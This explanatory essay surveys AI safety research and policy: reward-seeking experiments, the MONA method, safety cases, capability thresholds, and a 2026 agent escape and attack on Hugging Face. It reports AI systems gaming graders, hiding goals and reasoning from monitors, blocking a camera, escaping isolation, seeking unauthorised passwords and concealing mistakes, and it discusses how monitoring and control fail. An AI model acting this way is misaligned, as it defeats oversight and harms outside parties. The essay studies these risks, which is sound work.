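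*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It trains a model on artificial documents that give it different beliefs about what the grader rewards, then measures how much the model's behaviour follows the grader. The paper compares the open models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with versions of each that had learned to cheat, using tests of broken promises, ethical dilemmas, short programming tasks and longer coding work. Across these tests, training to cheat made the models more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences, and the increase was much larger for gpt-oss-120b.

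This is better evidence that the model values reward than cheating alone would be, because the researchers changed only the model's beliefs about reward. It shows that the model has a greater tendency to seek reward, but not that reward is its only goal, as it is for AIXI. Developers might also use the method during training to detect when a model is starting to cheat, but researchers have yet to test this.

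A model can also value reward without showing it. In a separate experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to try to please reward models. It pursued this goal in situations unlike its training and hid it from a program that questioned it. Simple tests of its answers did not uncover the goal either, but the researchers found a pattern inside the network, related to reinforcement learning, that was active when the model exploited a reward model's biases. The experiment shows that a language model can have such a goal and conceal it. Because the researchers trained the goal in deliberately, it does not show that training would produce one by accident.

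### MONA: taking the profit out of long plans

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used trained models to test an idea close to BoMAI's focus on the current episode. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains the model to maximize only the reward for the current step. This limits what the model gains from long plans without limiting its ability to make them.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action according to its own reward and the rewards that follow. In MONA, training ignores the later rewards and adds an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be:

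$$\text{ordinary: } r_i+\mathbb{E}\left[r_{i+1}+\cdots+r_T\right]\qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^{I}_i+r^{A}_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $T$ is the last step. (Ordinary training may also give later rewards less weight, which the formula leaves out.) In MONA, $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval. The model can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer expects them to help.

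#### Writing one's own tests

In the first experiment, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program that has to pass them. Another language model checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The first model can therefore cheat by writing correct tests that are far too easy.

Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the program then earns 1.0 on the easy tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits choosing easy tests with 1.9 and choosing thorough tests with 1.5, so it reinforces choosing easy ones. MONA credits both with 0.9, so it doesn't reinforce one choice over the other.

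Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and the same rewards. Ordinary training produced easy tests, along with programs that scored well on those tests but badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. MONA's programs scored lower on the model's own tests but higher on the separate set. Cheating occurred during training under both methods, so MONA did not succeed merely because its model never tried it.

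The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was already good at such problems. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They believe this instruction affected how it explored and learned, which is one reason for caution about applying the result to ordinary training.

#### Loans and a blocked camera

In another experiment, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers created synthetic data in which nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

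With ordinary training, the model's scores rose above the maximum possible without knowing nationality, even though the monitor penalised almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The model trained with MONA scored at about that maximum, and the same change had almost no effect on its performance. The researchers ran each method with five seeds. In one run they accidentally reversed the monitor's reward and got much the same results, so the penalty was probably not what taught the model to conceal the information.

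The last experiment is closer to tampering. An agent on a grid has to push one of two blocks into a hole, and a camera ends the task when it detects a block going in. The agent earns 1 point for each block and loses 0.01 for each step. If it pushes one block in after 5 steps, it earns 0.95, but if it blocks the camera and pushes both blocks in after 15 steps, it earns 1.85. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. With a good overseer, the MONA agent did not, because blocking the camera earned neither reward nor approval at that step.

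Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the overseer's approval in this task. The agent then sometimes needed to look more than one step ahead to do the job. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a planning distance long enough to finish the job but too short to make blocking the camera worthwhile.

#### Where the protection stops

The overseer has to judge an action before seeing its results. Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval in the loan task on the results when a fixed copy of a model made the decision. The cheating came back, because influencing the later decision in the first step could now earn approval.

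The MONA paper proves that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later ones, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control the later ones too. The theorem is about which behaviour is rewarded in training, so it does not guarantee that the trained model will behave well. A model that had come to value reward for some other reason, as Hacker-Opus did, might still make long plans to get it.

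MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write the expected answers into its program instead of computing them, and a chatbot can flatter a user in one reply. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making steps small enough for people to judge and using other methods to catch cheating within them.

This protection also makes it harder for a system to learn good actions that its overseer would not approve of. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. A system trained with MONA would struggle to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues thought in January 2025 that current systems probably did not need MONA, and recommended better monitoring first.

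MONA's single-step limitation is much more serious under the omnipotence test. An AI that could bring about any outcome at once would not need a multi-step plan, because it could take control of the overseer's approval in its current step. By the theorem, a MONA agent has an incentive to do so. MONA can therefore make a limited system safer by removing the incentive for slow, indirect cheating, but the system's safety still depends on its being unable to cheat in a single step.

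## Limits on AI power in deployed systems

Companies that release AI systems say openly that they rely, as MONA's designers do, on limits to what their systems can do. Yudkowsky objects to resting safety on guesses about an AI's limits. The companies would answer that they test their systems rather than guess.

### The inability argument

Developers can present the results of such tests in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI companies did.

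*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of safety argument that a developer of advanced AI could use, and compares them to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or someone who does not steal (trustworthiness). Or the head of a security company may vouch that the diamond is safe (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the word of a credible AI adviser.

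An inability argument claims that an AI could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if its developers removed every restriction on it. The argument has six parts:

1. A red team, whose members play the attackers, lists ways in which the AI or its users could cause a catastrophe.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which any AI able to carry out those plans should also be able to do. To test whether an AI could survive and copy itself on the internet, for example, they might ask it to set up an account on a website where people do small jobs for money.
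3. The AI fails the proxy tasks, even after further training on examples of people doing them.
4. This training would have brought out the ability if the AI had it.
5. The AI will not gain the ability while it is in use.
6. The red team is about as good at thinking of harmful plans as real attackers, or the AI itself, would be.

Only the failed tests are a direct measurement. Clymer and colleagues say that researchers do not understand well when training brings out a hidden ability, and that an advanced AI might deliberately hide what it can do. As a margin of safety, they therefore want the AI to fail much easier versions of the dangerous task as well. An AI that fails those is unlikely to succeed at the dangerous task after slightly better training.

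The omnipotence test would negate almost every premise of an inability argument. But an inability argument already goes part of the way towards the test, because it assumes that all locks and monitors have failed. A control argument relies on both the locks and the AI's inability to get past them. Of the four kinds of argument, only trustworthiness could pass the full test, or deference if the adviser is itself trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues expected that the main ways of justifying trust in advanced AI would need fundamental research advances.

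### The case for relying on inability

Anyone can refute an inability argument by getting the AI to do the task, but no comparable test could settle how an AI would behave with powers it does not have. Inability arguments also apply to the systems people actually use. AISI, explaining its early work on safety cases, reasoned that existing models lacked the capabilities for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. METR (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, still thought that current models' limited capabilities did more than their alignment to limit the risk of catastrophic loss of control. Christiano's view that designers can tolerate a gap in power if they know how small it must be supports the same approach.

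Even supporters of the argument that an AI is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities did not expect it to last. Clymer and colleagues rated tests for such capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but said they would not work for much more powerful systems. An AI that could do half of a large economy's mental work would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise expected early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to need other arguments, when the stakes would be higher. Developers who rely on inability therefore have to notice when a system gains dangerous capabilities and have another safety argument ready.

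### Capability thresholds

Many AI companies have a frontier safety policy, which sets out how they will keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* mentions twelve such policies. These policies often set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has to add safeguards.

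OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds for each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

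OpenAI's models went from the High threshold in cybersecurity to the Critical one in about seven months. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, was Critical. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

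Astra scored 100% on a public test, but OpenAI worried the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on that test than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws nobody had known about. Outside the automated tests, experts watched Astra break into a well-protected browser and operating system.

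The framework partly worked, because OpenAI recognised the change before release and delayed parts of Astra's development. But OpenAI could discover that Astra was Critical only by testing a model it had already trained to a high level. A threshold that requires safeguards during development protects people only if the tests come early and often enough, since a model can cross it between two tests.

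Once Astra was rated Critical, OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was too weak to do serious harm with cyberattacks. It relied instead on restricted access, monitoring and better model behaviour. In tests where people tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent and there were no other safeguards, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once. OpenAI does add other layers that check for misuse.

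### Measuring beyond the range of the tests

METR summarises a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

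An earlier evaluation used such a measurement to support an inability argument. METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of automating AI research or of copying itself and escaping control. It estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, which is still less than a working day.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, this method broke down. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model sometimes exploited flaws in the test or used methods that the task ruled out, and the result depended on how METR counted these attempts:

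- Counted as failures, which is METR's usual rule, they gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Counted as successes, they gave more than 270 hours.
- Left out altogether, they gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Its usual rule of counting cheating as failure is sensible for measuring how well a model programs. But a developer who wants to know what a model can bring about should not treat successful cheating simply as failure, because the model still got the result by another method.

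METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgement on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR adds that OpenAI had to approve its post before publication, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

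### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the cyber abilities of several models by running many AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from outside systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR found that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

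Nobody had realised that many of these agents had impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating. This fits the laboratory finding that training can produce models that pursue a score by harmful means. However, METR's conclusion about the agents' aim is an interpretation. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, which was far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and these were often unreliable.

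The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check. Agents that knew every fact would have known this, and might have had no reason to attack anyone. They would still have been cheating, so complete knowledge would not have made them trustworthy, but in this case it might have reduced the damage.

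#### Individual tests and group abilities

METR reports that the agents achieved things together that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. A test of one agent can miss this. If an agent succeeds at a break-in once in 200 attempts, a developer who tries it 20 times will probably see only failures. But if 1,200 such agents each try once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99%, and if they can communicate, one success may be enough for all of them. Clymer and colleagues had advised developers to assess the parts of an AI system separately and then assess what they could do together.

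The thresholds also gave no warning of the attack. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity, was not involved. OpenAI's 2025 framework had also listed "long-range autonomy" and "undermining safeguards" as subjects for further research, without the High and Critical thresholds it set for cybersecurity.

Tests can also be too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. OpenAI stopped using the model and built new tests from the failures. The company now says its evaluations are most useful when they match the length and variety of real tasks.

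#### Powerful models or weak security

People disagree about whether the incident revealed unexpected power or poor precautions. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in DT Next, reports that two employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, called the matter "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, which seemed to him to have had very bad security and careless training. But he thought other companies were not much better. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that AI systems escaped their tests and attacked outside systems.

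OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in which models, among other things, hid mistakes and looked for passwords they had no permission to use. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the company blamed both insufficient security and models that had advanced faster than it expected. The July attack surprised even someone who knew the field well. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account published by Planned Obsolescence, one of the people who investigated the attack called it a "major warning shot".

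Either explanation means that a safety argument contained a false premise, about the models in one case and about the barriers in the other. This supports Yudkowsky's warning that designers misjudge such limits. But the agents' powers were limited throughout, so their behavior is not evidence about what an AI with unlimited power would do. They needed one another's help, misunderstood the scorer, and, by OpenAI's account, reached only limited private data. A developer could accept everything in METR's report and conclude that OpenAI needed better measurements and stronger barriers, not a design safe at any level of power. We also can't estimate from the known cases how often such limits fail, because people investigate failures but seldom report limits that held.

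Stronger barriers did not end the problem. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training, improved its isolation and monitoring, and restarted its largest paused run on 28 August. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### What OpenAI asks for besides inability

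On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for safety cases that cover how models are trained. The company says developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

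The guidelines call for evidence that training does not teach bad behaviour, that barriers contain the model, and that monitors will catch what goes wrong. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some details. Developers should repair tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and keep records that no agent can alter. The programs that grade a model should not see its written reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its thinking. The guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

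According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI also requires someone outside the team that wrote the safety case to write a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the case and separately estimates the risk. Each of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the training run. If someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause all the runs that depend on it. Clymer and colleagues had proposed something similar to the dissenting report, a "risk case" that regulators would weigh against the developer's safety case as if the AI were on trial. They wanted outside experts to write it, whereas OpenAI assigns the dissenting report to one of its own staff.

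These rules make OpenAI less reliant on any single limit, but it still relies on limits in general. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the July incident showed why the company should not rely on isolation alone. It also says the company can't yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it depends heavily on isolation and monitoring at that stage. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out, which tests the barriers against current models, but a later model may find a way out that these teams missed.

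Monitoring also depends on limits to a model's power. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. By November OpenAI could also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to. Like Yudkowsky's pause button, these measures work only if a model can't do serious harm before it is stopped. OpenAI's rule that a run pauses automatically if a priority alert goes unanswered is an improvement, because a slow reply from staff no longer keeps the model running, but the monitor must still detect the problem.

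Monitors work best when a model writes out its reasoning in a form that people can follow, and future models may not do this. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had raised concerns about possible new designs that would be more capable but harder to understand or control. The researchers and the company disagree about the reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI's research leaders agreed with the three that keeping advanced models open to monitoring will require an industry-wide commitment.

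METR also notes that good behaviour can be hard to interpret. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing its misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In a test based on the July incident, Astra never tried to attack its surroundings, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of trials. Astra may be better behaved, but the trials alone can't rule out that it recognised the test.

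### Choosing a limit in advance

In December 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed common standards to restrict how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand.

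An inability argument is the claim that an AI happens to be too weak to do harm. Under this proposal, developers would deliberately keep the AI that weak until they had a better argument for its safety. This is reasonable, since no design passes the omnipotence test, but developers would have to measure a model's power correctly before it has too much.

OpenAI's preferred starting point is perplexity combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from letting a model reason step by step. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they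 can do. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Its proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.
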